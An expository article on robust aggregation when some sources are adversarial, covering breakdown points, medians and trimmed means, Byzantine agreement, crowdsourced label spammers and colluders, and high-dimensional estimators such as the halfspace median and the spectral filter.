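# Robust aggregation when a fraction of information sources are adversarial

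## Adversarial sources and what the guarantees assume

Robust aggregation is the study of rules for combining many reports into one judgement when some of the sources may be lying. A source is anything that supplies a report, such as a person, a sensor, a computer, a website, or an AI agent (a language model set up to act or answer questions). The report may be a number, a label or a text. Four research traditions have worked on the problem, largely separately. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied estimates that stay reliable despite bad data. Computer scientists who build distributed systems, in which many machines must act as one, have a theory of arbitrary failures, which they call Byzantine faults. Crowdsourcing researchers try to recover correct labels from online workers, some careless and a few hostile. Designers of reputation systems try to determine which strangers on a network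 deserve trust.

Suppose nine sources estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Seven are honest, meaning they follow the rules but may be mistaken, and they report 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103. The other two are adversarial, meaning they can report anything and coordinate with each other. The collector knows that up to two sources may be adversarial, but not which ones. In the usual notation, there are n = 9 sources, of which at most f = 2 are adversarial, a share ε = f/n of about 22%. What can an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the nine reports into one output, guarantee?

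Suppose the true value is 100, seven honest sources report the whole numbers from 97 to 103, and two adversarial sources report 104 and 105. No aggregation rule can guarantee an answer of 100, because the collector would receive the same list if the true value were 102, the honest sources had reported 99 to 105, and the adversarial sources had reported 97 and 98. The rule gives the same output in both cases, so it misses the true value by 1 or more in at least one of them. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give the general version of this argument. An adversary who controls a share ε of the data can make two different truths produce the same data, so some error remains even with an unlimited supply of reports. A rule can still guarantee that its output stays within some distance of the truth, or within the range of the honest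 reports, whatever the adversarial sources do. Any such guarantee rests on assumptions about the adversarial sources and, less obviously, about the honest ones.

### Noise, spam and lies

The honest reports in the example are already off by as much as 3. This noise tends to cancel out when the sources err independently.

A spammer is a source whose answers carry no information about the question. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines this precisely for yes/no labels. Let α be the probability that a worker answers yes when the truth is yes, and β the probability that the worker answers no when the truth is no. The worker is a spammer if α + β − 1 = 0, which means that the worker is equally likely to answer yes whether the truth is yes or no. Someone who flips a coin is a spammer. So is someone who always answers yes (α =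 1, β = 0), even though that person is right 90% of the time if the truth is yes for nine items in ten.

Workers who lie consistently have α + β − 1 below zero, but their labels are still useful. A worker who gives the wrong answer nine times in ten has α = β = 0.1. Raykar and Yu score workers by (α + β − 1)², which gives this worker 0.64, the same score as a worker who is right nine times in ten. Once the collector notices the pattern and flips the labels, they are as good as an expert's. Similarly, a source that always adds 20 to its estimate does no harm if the collector knows to subtract 20.

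A competent adversary will avoid behaving consistently. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, describe workers who label the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random. They also prove that when honest workers make no mistakes, k sophisticated adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest workers, so trying to separate the two groups is no better than random guessing.

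Coordination makes adversarial sources more damaging, and it is hard to detect from any one source. In the simulations in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), each spammer draws a label at random for every task, while colluding workers share a single random draw and all give that label. One colluder's labels therefore look just like a spammer's. But on a yes/no question, three spammers all agree only one time in four, while three colluders always agree and add three votes to the same side of a majority vote.

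All of these types are easier to define than to recognise. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) separates spammers from adversaries by effort and intent, neither of which shows in the labels. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that researchers disagree on whether spamming requires intent, and that genuine workers sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

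Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with teams of language models in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They distinguish faulty agents, which follow the protocol but get things wrong, from adversarial agents, which can behave arbitrarily. Because they assume that the other agents cannot tell the two apart, they set a bound that covers both. In their main experiments with seven agents, the bound is three, which allows for one adversary and two honest but weak models.

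### What the adversary controls and knows

The mildest of the standard adversaries comes from the statistician Peter Huber. In his model, each report comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution the adversary chose with probability ε. The adversary cannot see or remove honest reports. ε is the expected fraction of reports from the adversary's distribution, so the actual fraction can be higher. With nine reports and ε = 2/9, for example, three or more come from that distribution in about 32% of draws.

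Diakonikolas and Kane assume a much stronger adversary, in a model they call strong contamination. The adversary inspects all n honest reports and replaces up to εn of its choosing with anything it likes, where ε is below one half. The removals matter as well as the insertions. If nine honest sources reported the whole numbers from 96 to 104, the adversary could remove 96 and 97, and the seven remaining honest reports would centre on 101 instead of 100.

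A large enough sample limits how much an adversary gains by seeing the reports before corrupting them. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any method that works against an adversary who commits in advance can be adapted to work against the corresponding adversary who looks first. The collector gathers a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it, so the adversary cannot know which reports will count.

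The theorem requires a larger sample, whose size in the general bound grows with the fourth power of the original. Some increase is unavoidable. For example, to estimate how many of m possible values a uniform distribution uses, a collector needs only about √m reports if the adversary deletes reports without seeing them, but about m if the adversary sees them first. The theorem is therefore of little use to someone with nine sources and no prospect of thousands more.

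Distributed computing adds the question of when the adversary picks its victims. Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, sets out the main options:

- A static adversary chooses its f machines before the protocol starts.
- An adaptive adversary chooses them during the run, using what it has learned so far. (In statistics "adaptive" refers to seeing the data, which is a different power.)
- A mobile adversary can let go of one machine and seize another. It never holds more than f at once, but over a long run it may have held every machine.

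A protocol might save effort by leaving the decision to a small, randomly drawn committee. This is reasonable against a static adversary, but an adaptive one can wait for the draw and then corrupt the committee. Abraham notes that the distinction disappears for deterministic protocols, because the adversary can predict the whole run in advance.

The order in which sources report also matters. A "rushing" adversary sees the messages that honest members send it in a round before it has to send its own. If two of the nine sources are liars and see the honest reports of 97 to 103 first, they can report 104 and 105, which are just plausible enough to be accepted.

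### Agreement and accuracy

So far, a single collector has received every report. Often there is no collector, and the members have to reach a decision by exchanging messages, so a liar can tell different members different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The paper requires that all loyal generals decide on the same plan (Condition A) and that a small number of traitors cannot cause the loyal generals to adopt a bad one (Condition B).

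Condition A is easy to satisfy on its own. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) points out that members who always decide on the same preset value agree perfectly, as nine sources would if they all answered 0 to every question.

Condition B, that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, is the substantive requirement. Lamport and colleagues did not formalise it, because that would require saying precisely what a bad plan is. They illustrated it with a majority vote, in which a few traitors can swing the choice between attack and retreat only if the loyal generals were almost equally divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad."

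In a group of seven loyal generals and two traitors, five votes win. The traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals split 4 to 3, the closest possible split. By voting with the three, they can make the plan that most loyal generals rejected win 5 to 4. If the loyal generals split 5 to 2, the traitors can bring the smaller side up to only four votes, and it still loses.

When loyal generals are split between attack and retreat, it is fair to argue that neither choice is bad, because their opinions are the best available evidence of which plan is good. The argument is much weaker for questions that have a right answer. If four honest sources are right and three are wrong, two liars are enough to make the output false, and a false answer is clearly bad. Honest sources split on hard questions, so the protection is weakest on the questions where people most need it.

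Later work on distributed systems replaced condition B with validity, which ties the agreed value to what the honest members propose. Validity has many versions, and the choice between them matters. Strong validity requires that if all honest members propose the same value, they decide on that value. In the nine-source example, the seven honest sources propose seven different numbers, so strong validity permits any decision, even 5,000.

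Another possible requirement is that the decision be a value some honest member proposed, but no protocol can ensure this when there are many possible values. As *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) explains, an adversarial member can propose a value that no honest member proposed and otherwise act honestly, so its behavior doesn't reveal that it is adversarial. For measurements, *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) recommends convex validity, which requires the decision to lie within the range of the honest inputs, here 97 to 103. Median validity, another version that Civit and colleagues list, requires a decision close to the honest median of 100.

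None of these conditions requires the decision to be close to the true value. Suppose a shared calibration fault had added 10 to every honest reading, so that they ran from 107 to 113. A decision of 108 would satisfy convex validity and be wrong by 8. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged that if an input device is faulty, their solution can only guarantee that every processor uses the same input value. Their remedy for an important input was to install several separate devices, which helps as long as the devices do not all fail in the same way.

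### Five assumptions

Getting from a set of reports to a statement about the truth takes some combination of the following.

1. The adversarial share stays below some bound, and whoever designs the rule knows the bound.
2. Each controller counts once, however many names it uses.
3. Honest reports centre on the truth, and honest sources do not share their errors.
4. Honest sources follow the rule. Adversaries can lie to them but cannot change them.
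5. Equality or distance between reports tracks being right.

All four traditions assume some bound on the adversarial share. The limit is one half for medians and majority votes, and one third for agreement by unsigned messages without a collector. The existence of a bound matters more than knowing its value. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) observe that most robust estimators come close to their best accuracy only when given a tight upper bound on the corrupt share, which practitioners do not have. They give a general method for converting such an estimator into one that does about as well without being given the bound.

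Experiments in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) varied the assumed share of corrupt data from 1% to 46% while the true share stayed at 20%. Most of the estimators performed about the same throughout, but one lost accuracy when the assumed share was too low. A corrupt share that grows while the system is running is a more serious worry. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that this can happen in deployed teams of AI agents, where a malicious prompt may spread from one agent to the next, whereas the standard Byzantine model has a fixed number of bad members.

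Reputation systems depend above all on counting each controller only once. In a Sybil attack, which Douceur named in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), one controller poses as many separate sources. If the two liars in the example could register five more accounts, they would control seven of the fourteen sources. Distributed protocols usually assume that this can't happen. Lamport and colleagues, for example, assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, and suggest connecting the machines with fixed lines to ensure this.

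Guarantees in statistics and crowdsourcing depend most heavily on the quality of the honest reports. Diakonikolas and Kane show by counterexample that some assumption about this quality is necessary. Suppose a fraction ε of the honest reports equal the true value exactly and the rest never repeat a number. Without an adversary, the true value is the first number to appear twice. An adversary who may replace a fraction ε of the reports can remove exactly the ones that repeat, leaving nothing that identifies the true value.

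The usual assumption in crowdsourcing is that workers err independently. Raykar and Yu, for instance, treat the labels on an item as independent given its true label. In *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018) let almost half the workers collude perfectly but still require the rest to err independently. Protocols that aim only at agreement don't need an independence assumption, because they don't guarantee that the agreed answer is true.

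Those protocols do require honest members to follow the prescribed rule. Lamport and colleagues state explicitly that the loyal generals will all follow the algorithm. This is a modest assumption for a machine running fixed code. Adaptive and mobile adversaries can take machines over, but each captured machine counts towards f. The assumption fits AI agents less well, because an agent takes in other agents' messages as text and may change its answer because of them, without anyone having captured it. Even with no adversary present, the groups of language-model agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) frequently failed to reach a valid agreement within the round limit.

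Authors seldom state the assumption that closeness tracks correctness, because it is so natural for numbers and labels. A vote counts identical answers. Medians and trimmed means limit the influence of numbers far from the rest, which makes sense because an estimate of 101 is nearly right when the truth is 100. Closeness is a less reliable guide for text, since two long answers can differ by a single "not" and contradict each other, and two correct proofs of a theorem may not have a sentence in common. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by not using distance. Each agent asks its own language model to score its neighbours' answers between 0 and 1, then ignores up to F of those that score below its own answer, where F is the assumed bound on the number of bad neighbours. The filter's reliability is therefore limited by how well the model recognises wrong answers.

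## How far a minority can move an average, a median or a vote

If both adversarial sources in the nine-source example report 1,000, the nine reports sum to 2,700 and their mean is 300, although no honest source reported more than 103. The median, which is the fifth-highest report, is 101. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Discarding two at each end leaves the reports from 99 to 103, which also average 101. If the adversarial sources report a million instead, the mean rises to 222,300, but the median and trimmed mean are still 101.

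### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of adversarial reports that can push its output arbitrarily far. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defined it for ever larger samples, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for a fixed number of reports in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) states that version as k/n, where n is the number of reports and k is the smallest number of them that an opponent must alter to move the output without bound.

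For nine reports, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/9, since one liar can move it arbitrarily far. The trimmed mean that discards two reports at each end has a breakdown point of 3/9, because a third liar's report can escape the trimming. The median has a breakdown point of 5/9. If four liars report 1,000, the median is still an honest report, though the highest one. Some authors, including Loh (2023) in *Robust statistics*, instead use the largest fraction of liars that a rule can withstand, which is 4/9 for the median and 0 for the mean.

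Throwing out the suspicious reports and averaging the rest can fail because, as Loh warns, several outliers can mask one another. A common rule of thumb rejects anything more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the example, the two reports of 1,000 pull the mean up to 300 and inflate the standard deviation to about 374, so each lies only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean and passes the test. Measuring distances from the median makes them easy to spot, since half the reports lie within 2 of the median and these two are 899 away. The collector therefore needs a robust estimate before it can recognise the outliers.

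Neither test detects adversaries who both report 103. The median and the trimmed mean are again 101, the same as when the adversaries reported 1,000. Any two reports of 101 or more have the same effect on the median, so adversaries have no reason to tell it a conspicuous lie. The plain mean is now 100.67, which is closer to the truth than either robust estimate. Robust rules limit the worst-case error, but they can easily be less accurate than the mean when adversaries lie only slightly.

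### Why one half is the limit

No rule that shifts with the data has a higher breakdown point than the median. A rule shifts with the data if adding 10 to every report adds 10 to the output. Most sensible rules for estimating a quantity do this, since otherwise the answer would depend on where the scale's zero is.

Suppose six honest sources would report 98, 99, 100, 100, 101 and 102. If an opponent controls the last three and adds 1,000 to each, the collector receives 98, 99, 100, 1,100, 1,101 and 1,102. If the opponent instead controls the first three and subtracts 1,000 from each, the collector receives −902, −901, −900, 100, 101 and 102. Adding 1,000 to every number in the low list gives the high list, so the rule's outputs on the two lists differ by exactly 1,000. Both lists come from the same honest reports, so on at least one of them the output has moved by 500 or more from its honest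 value. The same argument works with any number in place of 1,000, so there is no limit to how far an opponent who controls half the sources can move the output.

Davies and Gather prove that, for n reports, no rule of this kind has a breakdown point above ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. This limit is 5/9 for nine reports and 3/6 for six.

The limit on the breakdown point depends heavily on the requirement that the rule's output shift with the data. If the collector knows in advance that the quantity lies between 0 and 200, it can cut off any output outside that range. The rule then has a breakdown point of 1, since even nine liars out of nine cannot push the output past 200. This helps if the known range is narrow. If the range is wide, a breakdown point of 1 guarantees little, because the output can be badly wrong and still fall within the range.

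Their other exception depends on the shape of the honest reports. The proof needs two halves that are indistinguishable under the rule, and even a slight difference between them can be enough to build a shift-following rule that survives that particular list. Davies and Gather mention data in which the signal is a small subset lying very close to a straight line. It may be possible to find that subset even when 99% of the data is noise. But an adversary who knows what the collector is looking for could imitate it. A more reliable way to get past one half is for the collector to check some answers itself.

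### The error below the breakdown point

The median's breakdown point of one half means that its error stays finite as long as most sources are honest, but that error can still be large. Below the breakdown point, what matters is the bias, which is how far adversaries can shift the output from its value without them. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, argue that the maximum bias at each adversarial share describes a rule's behaviour more accurately than its breakdown point does. They add that statisticians usually neglect it because it is hard to derive.

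It is easy to calculate how far a minority can move the median of single numbers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sources are adversarial and all report numbers above every honest report. The median is at about the 500th report from the bottom. The lowest 800 reports are all honest, so the median is the honest report 500/800, or 62.5%, of the way up the honest list, instead of 50%. In general, if a minority share ε of sources report numbers above every honest report, the median moves to the honest quantile 1/(2(1 − ε)).

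The size of the error depends on how widely the honest reports scatter. If they follow a normal distribution centred on the truth, the error is 0.32 standard deviations when the adversarial share ε is 0.2 and 0.97 when it is 0.4. Each additional percentage point of adversaries adds more error than the last. The first adds 0.013 standard deviations, while the step from 48% to 49% adds 0.29.

A trimmed mean does slightly worse than the median by this measure. If 20% of the reports are adversarial and very high, discarding the top and bottom 20% of all reports removes every adversarial report, but also the lowest quarter of the honest ones. The average of the remaining reports is 0.42 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.32 for the median.

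Adding sources does not remove this error if the adversarial share stays the same. With a share of one fifth, going from 1,000 sources to a million adds 199,800 adversaries, and the median still lands at the 62.5% point of the honest reports. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that, for shares below one fifth, the median's squared error is at most of the order of σ²(1/n + ε²), where n is the number of sources, ε is the adversarial share and σ is the standard deviation of the honest reports. The 1/n term is random error, which shrinks as sources are added, but the ε² term does not depend on n. At ε = 0.1 the two terms are equal when n = 100, so adding sources beyond a few hundred reduces the error very little. More sources do help if the new ones are more honest than the old ones. For example, if the number of liars stays at two while honest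 sources keep joining, ε falls towards zero and the error falls with it.

Peter Huber proved in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any rule that shifts with the data, in the limit of many reports. His result assumes that the honest reports are normally distributed. Loh sketches a proof that constructs two hard cases.

Two possible sets of honest reports can be drawn as bell curves, each with an area of 80%, whose peaks are 0.64 standard deviations apart. The outline that follows the higher curve at every point has an area of 100%, so an adversary with the remaining 20% can fill the gap between either curve and the outline. The collector then sees the same data whether the truth lies at the left peak or the right one, and any estimate misses at least one peak by at least 0.32 standard deviations. The median's worst error is also 0.32, so Diakonikolas and Kane's argument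 that two truths can produce the same data gives the exact minimum for the worst-case error here.

Huber's result that the median is optimal relies on the symmetry of the bell curve. Chen (1998), in *A note on bias robustness of the median*, extended the result to other symmetric distributions with a single peak, and proved that under several definitions of bias the median is no longer optimal when the honest reports are not symmetrically distributed. Cost estimates, for example, tend to have a long tail on the high side, so the optimality result does not cover them.

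Heavy tails in the honest reports raise the error of even the best rule. Diakonikolas and Kane give the rates, up to constant factors. If the honest reports are normally distributed, the error is of order ε standard deviations, and the median achieves it. If the collector knows only that their standard deviation is at most σ, the best possible error is of order σ√ε, and a trimmed mean achieves it. At ε = 0.01, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1 standard deviations. The second is larger because a limit on the standard deviation still allows 1% of honest reports to lie ten standard deviations from the centre, which shifts the mean by 0.1 standard deviations. A collector who sees such a cluster cannot tell whether it is honest information or an attack.

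### The price when nobody lies

A robust rule uses honest reports less efficiently than the mean does. Martin and Zamar (1991), in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, put the median's large-sample efficiency at 2/π, or about 64%, when all the reports are honest and normally distributed. The median of 1,000 such reports is therefore about as precise as the mean of 640.

Most of that loss is avoidable. Martin and Zamar searched a broad family of rules called M-estimates for the one with the smallest worst-case bias among those that reach a required efficiency. Their full solution assumes that the spread of the honest reports is known. The best rule is almost identical to one Huber had proposed. In Huber's rule, each report pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to its distance from the estimate, up to a fixed cap, and the final estimate is the point where the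 pulls balance. Reports near the centre therefore count as they would in a mean, while a report of 1,000 pulls no harder than one at the cap. In the nine-source example with two reports of 1,000 and a cap of 3, the pulls balance at 101.

Raising the efficiency from the median's 64% to between 90% and 95% requires only a fairly small increase in worst-case bias. An estimator with 10% more worst-case bias than the median can reach an efficiency of roughly 85% to 90%. At ε = 0.2, its worst-case bias would be 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.32. For a collector who expects liars to be rare, this looks like a much better choice than the median.

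### How accurate honest voters must be

A majority vote on a yes/no question is the median of reports that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a share ε of a large electorate always votes for the wrong answer, and each honest voter is right with probability p. The right answer then receives a share (1 − ε)p of the votes, so it wins a majority if p exceeds 1/(2(1 − ε)). This is the same expression that gave the median's position among the honest reports.

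| Adversarial share | Accuracy honest voters need | Median's worst error, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 0.32 |
| one third | 75% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 0.97 |
| 45% | 90.9% | 1.34 |
| 49% | 98.0% | 2.06 |

The table shows that when nearly half the voters are adversaries, an honest majority suffices only if the honest voters are nearly always right. When a third are adversaries, honest voters who are right 70% of the time lose the vote.

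Spammers, who answer at random, are far less dangerous than liars. If 20% of the voters flip coins, on average half of their votes go to the right answer, which then receives 0.8p + 0.1 of the total, where p is the honest voters' accuracy. This exceeds one half whenever p does, so coin-flippers make the result noisier without raising the accuracy that honest voters need.

In small groups, it also matters how far the honest voters' accuracy exceeds the threshold. In a group of nine with two liars, the threshold is 64%, so seven honest voters who are each independently right 70% of the time clear it. The right answer needs five of the seven honest votes and gets them with probability 65%, so the group does slightly worse than a single honest voter would alone. Without the liars, four of the seven votes would be enough, and the probability would be 87%.

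Adding voters in the same proportions helps in this case but hurts in others. With 900 voters, the vote reaches the right answer more than 99.9% of the time if each honest voter is right 70% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, which is below the threshold, the vote reaches the right answer 42% of the time with nine voters and about 1% of the time with 900. A larger crowd makes the outcome more certain, whether honest voters' accuracy is above or below the threshold. These calculations assume that honest voters err independently, which is doubtful for voters who learned from the same material.

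### When the honest experts' errors may be linked

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) drops the independence assumption. In its model, n experts each receive a private yes/no signal about a yes/no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. All honest experts have the same accuracy and report their signals truthfully, but their errors may be linked in any way. The k adversarial experts know the true answer and everyone else's report, and they can collude. The collector sees only how many experts said yes, and announces a probability that the answer is yes. Its loss is the distance between that probability and the truth, so announcing 0.8 when the answer is yes gives a loss of 0.2.

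Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal observer who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how their errors are linked. They use regret rather than loss alone because every rule would do badly if the honest experts knew nothing. They aim to minimise regret under the worst combination of linked errors and adversarial behaviour.

When the adversarial share is small enough, the optimal rule is the trimmed mean, which discards the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. With nine experts, two of them adversarial, and k = 2, six yes votes give 4/5, compared with 6/9 for a plain average. Seven or more yes votes give 1, and two or fewer give 0.

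How small the adversarial fraction ε must be depends on how informative the experts are. The general bound involves the prior probability of yes and the experts' accuracy on each answer. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the experts are right with probability p either way, the bound reduces to p ≥ 1/(2(1 − ε)), the threshold for the majority vote. When the bound is not met, the collector does best to announce the same answer whatever the experts report.

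The worst case shows how linked errors help the adversaries. Suppose that when the truth is yes, all seven honest experts say yes 86% of the time, and only two do the other 14%. When the truth is no, 86% of the time none of them says yes, and 14% of the time five do. The honest experts are then 90% accurate on average. The two adversaries always vote against the truth, so the collector sees either seven yes votes or two in both cases. Seven yes votes could be seven honest correct votes, or five honest mistakes plus two lies. The ideal observer, who sees only the honest votes, is never wrong, because seven or two yes votes mean the truth is yes, and five or none mean it is no. The trimmed mean is wrong 14% of the time, and no rule has a lower worst-case regret.

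That figure depends on the share of adversaries and does not fall as the number of experts grows. If errors were independent, a vote among 900 experts of this accuracy would almost never be wrong. But if any pattern of correlation is possible, 900 experts may provide no more information than nine. This standard is pessimistic, since real experts' errors are rarely correlated in the most harmful way. Even without adversaries, the worst-case regret at 90% accuracy is 0.10, so the two liars add only 0.04.

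The optimal rule is more cautious when the loss is the square of the distance from the truth, because confident mistakes are then penalized more heavily. In the same example, the collector announces 0.86 after seven or more yes votes and 0.14 after two or fewer, with a straight line in between. This version requires the collector to know the prior and the experts' accuracy, whereas the trimmed mean requires only the number of adversaries. Guo and Kong prove that a collector who knows neither the prior nor the experts' accuracy can do no better than always announcing one half.

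If up to k experts may be adversarial, a collector who must choose one option should discard k votes for each option and then follow one of the remaining votes at random. Suppose ten experts choose one option, five choose a second and two choose a third, and up to three may be adversarial. Discarding up to three votes for each option leaves seven, two and none, so the collector picks the leading option with probability 7/9. Like the trimmed mean, this rule is optimal only while the adversarial share is small.

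Guo and Kong also tested the rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 pictures from a standard collection of 50,000. The classifiers judged whether a picture belonged to a given class, such as cats. Guo and Kong then added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. The rule designed for squared loss had the lowest regret, with a majority vote close behind, while plain averaging quickly got worse as the number of adversaries grew. The majority vote and the randomised trimmed rule both reached about 96% accuracy. When there were few adversaries and they answered at random, plain averaging beat the optimal rule, which was too conservative for such weak adversaries.

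The majority vote's good performance is unsurprising because the classifiers were 85% to 90% accurate, and by the formula above, voters that accurate can withstand an adversarial share of at least 41%. Harder questions would better test the difference between the rules. However, Guo and Kong find that when reports can be more than a yes or a no, a small group of adversaries can attack a rule effectively.

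### Guessing the number of adversaries wrongly

Trimming requires a guess at f. For numbers without a known range, a guess that is too low can make the average badly wrong, while one that is too high loses some precision. Suppose the collector in the nine-source example expects one liar and discards one report at each end. One of the two reports of 1,000 remains, and the average of the seven reports left is 229. If the collector expects three liars and discards three at each end, the remaining reports are 100, 101 and 102, and their average is 101, the same as with the correct guess. Discarding four at each end leaves only the median.

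A wrong guess at the number of adversaries does less harm with votes, because a single vote can only be 0 or 1. Guo and Kong find that the worst-case regret of the trimmed mean grows roughly in proportion to the error in the guess. For nine experts with 90% accuracy and two adversaries, their model gives a regret of 0.14 for the correct guess. Guessing one raises it to 0.24, and guessing none, which amounts to a plain average, raises it to 0.30. Guessing three gives 0.18, and guessing four, which turns the rule into an ordinary majority vote, gives 0.23. Here too, overestimating does less harm than underestimating, so a collector who is unsure should lean towards trimming too much.

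## Reports with many components

A report can be a list of numbers. A reviewer might score an essay on 20 criteria, and a computer that helps train a machine-learning model sends one number for each of the model's parameters, which may number in the billions. An obvious way to combine such reports is to take the median of each component separately. Each median is as reliable as it would be for single-number reports, but small errors in many components add up.

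Suppose each report has d = 100 components and a share ε = 0.1 of the sources is adversarial. In each component, honest reports are independent and normally distributed around the truth, with a standard deviation of 1. As with single numbers, the adversaries can shift the median of each component by 0.14 standard deviations. If they shift all 100, the total error, measured as straight-line distance, is 0.14 × √100 = 1.4. With 10,000 components, it would be 14. *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median* (Chen and Tyler, 2002) gives the general formula, which is √d times the one-dimensional error.

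The adversaries can do this without sending any report that looks extreme. Suppose each of them reports a value exactly 1 too high in every component. About one honest report in six is at least that high in any given component, so no single entry looks odd. The whole report lies √100 = 10 from the truth, but a typical honest report lies about as far away because of its 100 independent errors. The collector can safely discard reports that lie much farther away, but as Diakonikolas and Kane point out, a stricter cutoff would also remove many honest reports.

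The plain mean actually does better than the median against this attack. It moves by 0.1 in each component, or 1.0 in total.

### Three medians

The median can be generalised to lists of numbers in several ways. One is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each report pulls the estimate towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, and the geometric median is where these pulls balance. A minority of reports therefore cannot move it arbitrarily far, and its breakdown point is one half, the same as for the component-by-component median.

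The geometric median's error still grows with the number of components. In the example, honest reports lie about 10 from the truth in all directions, so their pulls on an estimate at the truth cancel. If the estimate moves a distance t away, each honest report pulls it back with an average force of about t/10. The 10% of reports that are adversarial can all pull it away with a force of 1 each, so it settles where 0.9 × t/10 = 0.1, which gives t ≈ 1.1. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) puts the error of both the geometric and coordinate-wise medians at the order of ε√d, where ε is the adversarial fraction and d is the number of components.

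The statistician John Tukey proposed the halfspace median in 1975. It is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest number of reports that any flat cut through it leaves on one side. Since the definition covers every direction, adversaries gain nothing by spreading their error over many components. Chen and Tyler's formula gives a worst error of 0.28 for normal data at ε = 0.1, whether there are 100 components or 10,000. No rule that shifts with the data can guarantee less than 0.14.

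The drawback of the halfspace median is its lower breakdown point. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) proves that, for reports with d components, the breakdown point is at least 1/(d + 1) and can be as high as 1/3 if the honest reports are symmetric. With 100 components, the guaranteed minimum is under 1%.

The 1/3 figure comes from an attack in which all the adversaries report the same distant point. Any cut through the true centre leaves at least half of the honest reports on each side, so the centre has a depth of (1 − ε)/2 as a share of all reports. The distant point has a depth of at least ε, because the reports lying on it count towards both sides of any cut through it. Once ε passes 1/3, the distant point is deeper than the centre. This calculation is for large samples. Liu, Zuo and Wang (2016) later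 derived the exact value for a finite number of reports, which depends on the number of components, in *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Worst error, 100 normal components, ε = 0.1 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component-by-component median | 1/2 | 1.4 | Low |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | 1.1 | Low |
| Halfspace median | At least 1/101, up to 1/3 under symmetry | 0.28 | Exponential in the number of components |

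The halfspace median takes too much computation for most uses. Finding it is NP-hard in general, which means that computer scientists know no fast method and doubt that one exists. Its advantage in accuracy also depends on the shape of the honest data. Chen and Tyler worked out a case in which the components follow independent Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails. In that case, the halfspace median's error also grows with √d. At 100 components and ε = 0.1, its error is 3.6, twice the 1.8 of the component-by-component median.

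### The spectral filter

In 2016 two groups independently found methods that are fast and accurate when reports have many components. The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues works because the collector only needs to identify the adversaries that move the mean.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 sources are adversarial and each reports a point 10 from the truth, in a random direction. Their reports look like honest ones, but their errors mostly cancel and shift the mean by only about 0.1, less than the shift of about 0.3 from the honest sources' own noise. To shift the mean substantially, the adversaries have to err in a shared direction, which increases the variance of the reports in that direction.

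In the example, the shared direction is the one in which all 100 components rise together. Honest reports have a variance of 1 along it, and the adversarial reports are all 10 from the truth, so the variance of the whole set is 9.9. More generally, Diakonikolas and Kane show that adversarial reports that shift the mean by s must lie on average s/ε from the truth in that direction, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. A shift of 1 adds about 10, which is easy to detect. A shift of 0.1 adds only about 0.1 and may go unnoticed, but it does little harm.

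The filter repeats four steps:

1. Find the direction in which the reports vary most. This is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, which standard software computes quickly.
2. Compare the variance in that direction with the variance that honest reports should have. If it is not much larger, stop and output the mean of the remaining reports.
3. Otherwise, reduce each report to its position along that direction, and remove the reports that lie further out than the honest distribution can explain.
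4. Start again with the reports that are left.

One round is enough in the example because the adversaries are 10 standard deviations out along the chosen direction, and fewer than one honest report in a million lies beyond 5. Adversaries who split into groups that push in different directions take more rounds to remove, but each group moves the mean less.

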